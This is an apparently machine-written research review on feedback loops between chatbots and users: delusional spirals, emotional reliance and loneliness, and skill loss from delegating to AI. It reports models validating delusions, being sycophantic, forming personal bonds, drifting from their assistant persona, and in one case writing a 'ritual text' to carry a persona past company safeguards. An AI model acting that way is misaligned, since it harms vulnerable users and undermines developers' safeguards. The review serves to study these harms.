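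Overall averages can also hide how a conversation develops. On the website, the two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end. GPT-5's pattern is what negative feedback would look like, since the response strengthens as the user gets worse. But its responses were not always well grounded. In one conversation, the simulated user said he was calling a crisis line, then that he was in an ambulance, and then that he had reached the hospital. He seemed to be typing throughout, but GPT-5 responded as though nothing were odd.

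The sample was small, and the two graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41. Kirgis and colleagues also used ChatGPT's temporary mode, which kept earlier conversations from influencing later ones but meant the study could not measure any effect of memory.

The main weakness of simulated users is that their instructions determine how they respond. A model told to play a trusting seeker will be easily led, so a spiral between it and a chatbot can't show how easily people are led. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two clinically trained researchers checked whether simulated messages expressed the intended distress and delusions. They rated each message by itself, which tests whether a patient might write something like it, but not whether a patient would have written it in response to the chatbot's previous reply.

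Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, avoided the problem by sending 15 models the same 30 scripted messages. The messages, one for each simulated day, portray a stressed and isolated man who gradually becomes psychotic. Four raters judged when each model began to treat his ideas as a possible symptom.

| Model | First treats the ideas as a possible symptom | Days on which it advises stepping away from the chatbot |
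|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

Some models recognized the problem without acting on it. The two GPT-5.1 models came to describe the man's state in clinical terms, but they kept offering him their own support and never suggested that he take a break from them. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested a break almost every day from the third day onwards, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature. The test used only one script, which ends in psychosis, so it can't show how often a model that reacts this early would alarm someone who was merely tired and worried.

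### Replaying real conversations

Real transcripts contain messages that simulations would not produce. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 stretches of conversation, most of them about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm. A newer model wrote a reply to each of the user's messages, with the preceding conversation always taken from the original transcript. A language model judged the replies. The table shows how often the replies contained delusional content and how often they expressed a personal bond with the user.

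| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Personal bond |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies whose source the researchers could identify, yet it did much better in the rerun. The researchers had picked these parts of the conversations because the replies were harmful, so almost any new attempt would look like an improvement. The original system may also have had instructions or memories that the rerun lacked. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's rerun than with the original replies. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional content is still less than a third of GPT-4o's rate in the rerun.

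Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond in 27.0% of its replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original transcripts, but still did not do so in more than a third.

Longer histories made several of these behaviours more common. Adding 350 earlier messages to the context raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of similar behaviour already in it. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

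Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave five models the same delusional conversation history and found that it made some less safe and others safer. The earlier messages apparently served as a warning to the models that became safer. In the toy model, this is the difference between +k·h and −k·h.

In the replays, the user's next message always comes from the old transcript, so the chatbot's answers can't change what he writes. *DelusionEval* therefore tests only how the chatbot responds to the user.

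### Recovering after a bad reply

If a chatbot's own earlier replies are mainly what keeps a delusional conversation going, its ability to change course matters at least as much as avoiding the first bad reply. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing that ability separately. Their estimates suggest that halving the chatbot's influence on its own later replies would cut the rough loop gain calculated earlier from about 0.35 to 0.11, whereas halving either the user's influence on the chatbot or the chatbot's influence on the user would only halve the gain.

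In a test described in *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025), Anthropic had its models pick up real conversations partway through. Older versions of Claude had conducted these conversations, some of them badly. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, up from 36% for Opus 4.1.

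The results for sycophancy were much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. It attributed Haiku's better score to training that emphasized pushback, which users can find excessive, and said it had made Opus less prone to pushing back. People may therefore like a model less if it readily corrects itself, and so give it lower approval ratings.

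Asking a chatbot to forget earlier messages does not reliably undo their effect. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested this with a simulated user who insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question and then withdrew it. In one example, a model correctly answered that toads are technically frogs, gave in when the user insisted that they were different species, and stuck to the wrong answer after the user told it to ignore everything he had said. The tests covered seven fairly small open-weight models, each on two sets of questions.

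| What happened after the pressure | Combinations that returned to normal |
|---|---|
| The user retracted the claim, the system ordered a reset, or the model checked its own answer | 2 or 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| The conversation was deleted | 14 of 14 |

Deleting text from the conversation is bound to work, since it leaves the model with little more than the original question. Adding trustworthy evidence also helped, raising accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9% with the whole conversation still in place. But that evidence came from the answer key, which a chatbot wouldn't have when talking to someone about a new theory of physics.

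Two other approaches change how the model responds without changing the conversation so far. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant character. In one conversation about AI consciousness, the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B drifted from that character and told the user that he was a pioneer of a new kind of mind. When the researchers reran the conversation and prevented the drift, the model hedged and nudged him towards healthier behaviour. This is a single example, and the user's messages were fixed in advance.

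*AI Psychosis* (2026) tested a method closer to an ordinary feedback controller. Before each reply, the chatbot received a score for how delusional the user's latest message was and an instruction to respond accordingly. Simulated users, modelled on real people's online posts, then used less delusion-related language. The method depends on accurate scores, but a language model and human raters often disagreed when labelling delusions in the chat records.

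It is less clear whether any of these repairs would help the person. Contradicting a delusion often fails in therapy, and the four-path model can't show whether a chatbot would do better. The model counts only delusional messages, so any other message, including a careful correction, has no effect in it.

A fix to a chatbot may also not last, because the user can reintroduce the delusion. One user whose logs Moore and colleagues studied asked a chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into a series of new conversations, revising it along the way.

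## Whether emotional reliance on chatbots feeds itself

Someone who talks to a chatbot for company could get caught in a loop even if he never develops a false belief. Suppose he feels lonely after moving to a new city and spends his evenings talking to a chatbot. He goes out less and makes fewer friends, so a few months later he is lonelier and talks to it more. The conversations might also make him crave more of them, whether or not he is lonely. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults in which a third had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day.

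### Which sign makes the loop reinforce itself

Let L be how much lonelier he is than usual, and U how much more than usual he uses the chatbot. From one week to the next,

L(t+1) = a·L(t) + c·U(t)

U(t+1) = b·U(t) + d·L(t)

The coefficient a is the share of loneliness that carries over to the next week, and b is the share of use that does. Craving raises b because it makes use lead directly to more use. The coefficient d, presumably positive, measures how strongly loneliness drives him to the chatbot.

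The sign of c, the effect of use on later loneliness, then decides what kind of loop this is. If c is negative, the chatbot relieves his loneliness, which reduces his reason to use it, so the loop limits itself. If c is positive, the loop reinforces itself. As long as a and b are below 1, the loop gain is

c·d / [(1 − a)(1 − b)]

and escalation begins when it exceeds 1. The table uses illustrative values of a = 0.8 and d = 0.3. It shows what happens if the new city adds the same amount of loneliness every week.

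| Effect of use on loneliness (c) | Carry-over of use (b) | Loop gain | Eventual rise in loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | Two thirds of what it would be without the chatbot |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | The same as without the chatbot |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Twice as large |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | Grows until something stops it |

In the third row, the loop doubles his loneliness and then settles, which is closer to a dependence trap than to runaway escalation. In the last row, the effect on loneliness is the same but the habit is stronger, and that is enough to make the loop escalate.

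### A habit with a tipping point

This linear model can't explain why one person stays a light user while another, who started out only slightly keener, becomes a heavy one, but an older model from economics can. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988), past consumption builds up a stock that fades with time, and a larger stock makes people want to consume more now. In a steady state, consumption exactly replaces what fades. If the stock affects consumption strongly enough, some steady states are unstable, so someone who starts slightly above an unstable state uses more and more, while someone who starts slightly below it eventually stops.

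As an illustration, suppose a habit stock S loses 20% of its value each week and gains one unit for every hour of chatbot use. Suppose also that weekly use, in hours, is

10·S² / (S² + 400)

S stays constant when use equals 0.2·S, because use then replaces what fades. This happens at S = 0, 10 and 40, which correspond to zero, two and eight hours of use a week. The levels at zero and eight hours are stable, but the one at two hours is not. Someone just above two hours a week drifts up towards eight, and someone just below drifts down to zero. At first, their distance from two hours grows by about 12% a week.

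The threshold also determines how long a break has to be to end the habit. If a heavy user stops for six weeks, his stock falls from 40 to 10.5, and when he resumes, the habit slowly returns. After seven weeks the stock is 8.4, and the habit dies out. Becker and Murphy use the same instability to explain why people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey".

Their consumers also plan ahead for the effect of today's consumption on tomorrow's cravings. Critics find this implausible, because many addicts are ambivalent about their habit and try to restrain themselves. The tipping point doesn't depend on planning, though, and the illustration leaves it out.

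None of the trials and surveys described below fitted this model, or any other with a tipping point, to data on chatbot use. They mostly compared group averages, which could hide a threshold that differs from person to person.

### Trials that changed the chatbot

After their survey, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each of the same adults to one of five versions of the language model Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to extremely warm. They made the versions by adding or subtracting a "steering vector", a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

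| Measure | Warm minus cold, on average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, and faster with warmer versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, and faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

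Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They compare this with addiction, in which people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. For every 23 people who used a warm version of the chatbot, about one more showed this pattern than among 23 who used a cold version. But ordinary fluctuation can also move the two ratings in opposite directions over four weeks, so 23% isn't an estimate of how many people became dependent.

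The sadness grew mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may have been a reaction to the end of the study. At that point 44% chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, with no significant difference between the warm and cold groups. Participants grew most attached to the moderately warm version, and very warm versions put them off. By the study's measure, the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the level that produced the most attachment.

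Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health or on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. In terms of the two equations, the trial suggests that warmth strengthens craving, but not that it makes people lonelier. The evidence on craving is indirect, because everyone followed the same schedule and could only say what they intended to do later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that such intentions may create "self-reinforcing cycles of demand". They base this on a correlation between sadness at parting and the wish for future companionship, which would also appear if some people get attached more easily than others.

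In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned people to type or to speak with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

The study's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum rather than being randomly assigned an amount, so heavy use may have caused their loneliness or resulted from it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using one at all raises or lowers loneliness.

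### Trials that changed whether people used one

Estimating c requires assigning some people to use a chatbot and others not to. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial had 12,365 participants, and that the first group ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, although they found the conversations pleasant.

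This is the strongest evidence that c can be positive, and the increase in meals eaten alone fits the idea that chatbots displace human contact. But the harm may not be specific to conversations with an AI. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, and writing about one's troubles in a diary every day might do the same. The participants were also told to have these conversations, and people who choose to talk to a chatbot when they feel bad may benefit more.

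Smaller trials compared chatbots with other activities. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with the companion app Replika or played word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that among the 183 participants, the app had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and that the word games were more habit-forming four weeks later. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students, in which texting a randomly chosen fellow student reduced loneliness, but a supportive chatbot helped no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

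Other studies have found that chatbots can reduce loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested a caring chatbot they had built on GPT-3, and it eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Sasin, a Thai business school, adds in a summary with the same title that the benefit appeared throughout a week of daily use and exceeded what participants had expected. The longest-lasting benefit was in a study of Replika, whose users were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*.

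Some of the disagreement probably comes from comparing chatbots with different alternatives. Talking to a chatbot can be better than being alone but worse than talking to the friends someone would otherwise have called. The effect may also change over time, since relief comes within minutes while a neglected friendship takes months to fade. A week-long trial would then measure a negative c even if the long-run value is positive.

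Relief also doesn't guarantee that the loop limits itself. It lowers c, but it raises b by giving the user a reason to come back the next time he feels bad, just as painkillers can be habit-forming partly because they relieve pain.

### Agreement that discourages apologies

A chatbot's advice might also reduce human contact. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight turns. One version of the model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat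 them as the opposite (Cheng and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

After the live conversations, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to repair the conflict by apologizing, making amends or changing their behaviour. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for being in the right and 21% to 28% for repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received agreeable responses apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

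In the live experiment, people also trusted the agreeable version's competence 8% more and its morality 9% more, and they were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference between the agreeable and critical chatbots may therefore come from the critical one, which could have made people unusually contrite and keen to avoid it. The experiments measured intentions after a single conversation. They support two links in a possible loop, in which a chatbot's agreement makes people less willing to mend a relationship and more willing to return to the chatbot. Researchers would need to follow people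 for months to find out whether the unrepaired quarrel then makes them lonelier, and whether that loneliness leads them back to the chatbot.

### Following the same people for a year

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it intensively at first tended to still do so, and also used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

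The second survey measured heavy use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Its results fit the displacement loop, but someone who had lost touch with friends for other reasons would give the same answers. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for initial wellbeing and final use, initial use no longer predicted later wellbeing. Persistent heavy use doesn't show that use feeds itself either, because shyness may make someone a heavy user in both years.

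*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) used surveys of more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months to look for effects in both directions. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. People who felt less socially connected, on a broader and more stable measure, later increased their use, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence for each half of the loop therefore comes from a different measure, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

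The second result supports the simplest alternative to the loop, that lonely people use chatbots more. In the model, d would be positive and c zero. Heavy users would still be lonelier than light users in surveys, even though the chatbot had done them no harm.

### What would establish the loop

Repeated surveys would have to compare each person with their own usual level, and show that they use the chatbot more after a lonelier week and become lonelier after a week of heavier use. Both effects should appear in the same people and on the same measure of loneliness. If displacement is the cause, time with friends should fall after use rises but before loneliness increases, so the surveys would have to be weekly or even daily to catch the order. If craving is the cause, use should lead to more use even in weeks when loneliness hasn't changed.

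Even that pattern could have another cause. A breakup might make someone talk to a chatbot right away and feel lonelier over the following weeks, as their friends take sides. Researchers could deal with this by randomly choosing when to encourage each person to use the chatbot more or take a break from it, then measuring what follows.

They would also have to keep measuring after the encouragement stops. In the third row of the first table, a disturbance eventually shrinks by about 7% a week, and in the last row it grows by about 3%. After four weeks the two differ only modestly, at 75% and 113% of the original size, but after six months they are at 15% and 217%.

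Follow-up studies so far show little sign of escalation. People who had a single conversation with one of Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots were no more interested in AI companionship a month later than those who had talked to a cold one, and Replika proved less habit-forming than word games. But if use has a tipping point, a small increase should fade and only a large one should last. A better test would be to survey the French participants again several months after their 28 days, to see whether those who had talked to an AI every day still used it more than the control group and were still lonelier.

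## How relying on AI can erode skill

Relying on AI can create a similar loop that erodes skill. A trainee accountant might give some of her spreadsheets to an AI model because it makes fewer mistakes than she does. She then gets less practice, falls further behind the AI, and hands over more of her work. Choudhuri and colleagues proposed a "cognitive debt cycle" of this kind in a survey of 299 STEM students, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026).

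Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, modelled the cycle with two equations. They proved that it can trap even people who sensibly shift work towards whoever makes smaller errors, themselves or the AI.

### Skill and delegation as one system

Let θ be the trainee's skill, from 0 to 1, where 1 means flawless work, and let p be the share of tasks she delegates. The AI's skill, θₐ, stays fixed. In its simplest form, the model is

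dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)·[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δ·p·θ]

dp/dt = κ·p(1 − p)·[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents practice, which grows with the share of tasks she does herself and with how much she still has to learn. Δ·p·θ represents forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and with how much skill she has. Δ is how fast she forgets relative to how fast she learns.

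In the second equation, (1 − θ)² is the size of her errors and (1 − θₐ)² is the size of the AI's. Delegation rises when her errors are larger and falls when the AI's are larger, and κ sets how fast it changes. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) slow the changes in θ and p near 0 and 1, so both stay within that range. Unlike the operators in the trust models described earlier, she always knows exactly how well she and the AI perform.

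Suppose first that her employer decides how much she delegates. Only the first equation then matters, and her skill stops changing when practice balances forgetting, at

θ* = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2, her skill settles at 0.82 if she delegates a tenth of her tasks, 0.50 if she delegates a third and 0.11 if she delegates four fifths. Each level is a stable equilibrium that she reaches from any starting skill between 0 and 1, because practice adds skill faster than forgetting removes it below that level and more slowly above it. If the employer later cuts delegation, her skill recovers, so forgetting alone doesn't keep it permanently low.

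When she chooses for herself, the system becomes bistable. At one stable end she has full skill and delegates nothing, and at the other she has no skill and delegates everything, which is a dependence trap. Between them is an equilibrium where her skill equals the AI's and practice balances forgetting:

θ = θₐ, p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δ·θₐ)

For an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2, the equilibrium is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 0.5/1.5, or one third. This equilibrium is a saddle: it attracts the states on one line through it and repels all others nearby. If the person delegates slightly more than a third, her skill falls below the AI's, and she then delegates even more. At κ = 3, the value in the paper's illustrations, the distance from the saddle doubles about every two units of the model's time.

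The line of attracted states separates the two basins of attraction. The table follows two learners who start on opposite sides of this line, both exactly as skilled as the AI.

| Time | First learner's skill | Share she delegates | Second learner's skill | Share she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 22% | 0.46 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 15% | 0.40 | 54% |
| 8 | 0.76 | 3% | 0.18 | 96% |
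| 20 | 0.93 | 0% | 0.04 | 100% |

The boundary is lower for people with less skill, so beginners can delegate less before crossing it. Huang and Vishnoi put it at only about 7% delegation for a skill level of 0.2.

### Why better AI enlarges the trap

Learners fall into the trap because delegating lowers their error at first. In one of the paper's examples, a learner with a skill of 0.4 delegates 30% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. Her average error is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.327, compared with 0.36 if she worked alone. Solving the equations shows that this advantage lasts only about a quarter of a unit of time. Her error eventually settles at the AI's error of 0.25, while the error of someone who starts with the same skill and practises alone approaches zero.

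Huang and Vishnoi prove that any gain from delegating to an AI eventually ends, and that a learner who is already as good as the AI never gains at all. Even a learner who reaches full skill stays slightly behind someone who never delegated.

This conclusion depends largely on the model's assumption that practice eventually leads to perfection, so a persistent learner overtakes any imperfect AI. If practice could never make her as good as the AI, she would lose her skill by delegating everything, but the work would always be better than she could have done herself.

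A better AI lowers the boundary. At an AI skill of 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 11%. The boundary never rises as skill falls, so the limit for someone with a skill of 0.5 is now at most 11%. The first learner in the table, who started at 25%, would therefore end up in the trap as well. Any learner who starts with some delegation and less than full skill would end up there if the AI were good enough.

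The early gain also lasts longer with a more skilled AI. Once the AI's skill reaches about 0.78, the time at which a learner who starts at 0.4 falls behind for good jumps from 1.48 to 3.95 units. She still first falls behind the person practising alone at about 1.48, but later delegates so much to such a skilled AI that she briefly regains the lead. A trial that ended before she first fell behind would show only the benefit. However, the trap does less damage to finished work, because a learner stuck with an AI of skill 0.8 has an error of 0.04 instead of 0.25.

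### Moving the boundary

Huang and Vishnoi suggest making delegation less appealing, for instance by adding friction to the software or rewarding practice. They model this as a penalty λ added to the AI's error. At λ = 0.11, the learner treats an AI with a skill of 0.5 like one with a skill of 0.4, because 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.6². The saddle moves to a skill of 0.4 and a delegation of 43%, which is enough to save the second learner in the table.

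A teacher could get the same result by penalizing AI-written work. In the paper's version of this penalty, detected work counts as an error of 1 − θₐ instead of (1 − θₐ)², or 0.5 instead of 0.25 here. The teacher would have to detect 44% of AI-written work to match a λ of 0.11.

Learners could also cut back on AI use faster whenever their own work beats the AI's. This widens the range of starting points that lead to high skill, but only for people who are already better than the AI. It doesn't help beginners, who need help most, because they never see the evidence that would make them cut back.

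The paper also tests eight changes to the assumptions, including noisy decisions, two separate skills, an AI that improves over time and learners who pick up something from the AI's output. Two stable outcomes remain in every case, though for some changes only simulations support this. Learning from the AI raises the trapped learner's skill but doesn't remove the trap. If this learning is as strong as forgetting, the trapped learner's skill is half the AI's.

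All eight variants assume that people delegate more whenever the AI does better. The trap can disappear in models built differently. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), for example, bistability disappears if skill adapts fast enough relative to people's switching. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes workers who move up through skill levels by effort and slip back down over time. More AI assistance can lower their long-run productivity, even if the AI is fully reliable, when the loss from deskilling exceeds the immediate gain. Because the level of assistance is fixed in that model, a worker's starting skill level has no effect on the long-run average, so AI can do lasting harm to productivity without a trap.

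An appendix to Huang and Vishnoi's paper explains how to estimate their model from records of repeated tasks. Researchers would need to know how much each person delegates and how large the AI's errors are on comparable tasks. They would also need to test people without AI on randomly chosen tasks, because people may delegate the tasks they find hardest.

The worked example uses invented data. Over four periods of 50 tasks, delegation rises from 20% to 38% and skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The fitted model has its saddle at a skill of 0.80 and a delegation of 9.6%, which means that, under the model, the learner is heading for the trap. The example shows how the calculation works but gives no evidence that any real person follows the equations. Even real data of this size could hardly contradict the model, because there would be only three period-to-period changes from which to fit two rates.

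### What happens when the AI is gone

Experiments support the model's first equation, at least in the short term. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students practising maths. Students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without it, but scored 17% worse on a later test, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. A third group, whose version gave hints but withheld answers, solved 127% more practice problems than students who practised alone, but did no better on the test.

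In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect in experienced programmers. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this half scored 4.15 points lower than the other half (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). That is 15% of the total, although the paper reports 17%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

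The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
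| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners. But if the pattern holds, the share of tasks someone delegates is too crude a measure. The people in the first and last rows both let the AI write the code, but their scores differ by 47 points.

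Assistance may also make unaided practice less effective. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with AI, but then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. The two-equation model assumes that people always learn from working unaided. If someone gives up sooner because she is used to instant answers, she learns less from the tasks she still does herself, so she can delegate less before she forgets faster than she learns.

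Experienced practitioners may also lose skill after they start using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, and then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

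The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed that winter. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk suspected the drop was partly due to overreliance. A doctor who has come to wait for the AI's marks may simply be searching less carefully, a habit she could break much faster than she could relearn a lost skill. Other colonoscopy data are more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal.

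The best-known evidence of a lasting effect, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is weaker. In three sessions, 54 adults wrote essays, each using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas and had trouble quoting their own essays. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched from ChatGPT to no tools or the reverse. Those who gave up ChatGPT showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands.

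Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in a published comment that the study needed about 159 participants. The fourth session reused earlier essay topics, and no group kept its old tool on a familiar topic, so the effect of switching tools is hard to separate from the effect of repeating a topic. Weaker connectivity could also reflect lower motivation or a different strategy.

Huang and Vishnoi cite the fourth session as a sign that the order of learning matters, partly because people who started without ChatGPT later quoted their essays more accurately. But Stanković and colleagues point out that the preprint reports the opposite result elsewhere.

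### Telling a trap from ordinary forgetting

Most of these studies measured a single drop in skill after one period of AI use. Huang and Vishnoi's model predicts such a drop, but so does the version with fixed delegation, which has no trap. In the colonoscopy study, the date determined whether the AI was on, so a doctor whose skill was slipping could not respond by using it more. In the school and programming trials, the researchers decided who had access. The model's second equation, which creates the trap by having people delegate more as their skill falls, remains almost untested.

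The closest evidence on whether losing skill makes people delegate more is in the second row of the table of programmers, where four people moved within about 20 minutes from asking the AI questions to having it write the code. In pilot versions of the experiment, 35% of participants on one platform used AI although their instructions forbade it, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. These people clearly found delegation attractive, but they were also under time pressure, and nobody measured whether a loss of skill made them delegate more.

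Longer records may not distinguish a trap from ordinary forgetting. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI can solve, and this did lasting harm to their performance on later supervised questions. A trap would produce lasting harm, but so would ordinary forgetting for as long as students kept using ChatGPT.

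The two explanations predict different outcomes for people who start with similar skill. If delegation is fixed at a third, differences shrink, and learners who start with skills of 0.3 and 0.7 both end at 0.5. If people adjust their delegation, small differences near the boundary grow. To test this, researchers could randomly assign beginners to slightly different amounts of AI use for a few weeks, then let everyone choose freely and test them without AI every month. If there is a trap, the beginners would eventually split into a skilled group and a dependent group, with few people in between, and their early assignment would affect which group they joined. Without random assignment, the two groups might form only because some people were keener to learn from the start.

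A break from the AI would be just as informative. If the second learner in the earlier table stops using it at time 20, practice raises her skill from 0.04 to 0.19 after two units of time and to 0.50 after a little over four. If she goes back to delegating a quarter of her tasks after the shorter break, her skill falls again, because the limit on delegation at that skill level is about 7%. If she waits until the end of the longer break, her skill matches the first learner's starting level and she recovers fully. Under ordinary forgetting with fixed delegation, the length of the break would not affect her final skill.

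So she can recover the lost skill even inside the trap. She stays there because every unaided attempt turns out worse than the AI's, so comparing the results gives her no reason to persist. Recovery may well be easier in reality than in the model, where relearning is exactly as slow as learning for the first time.

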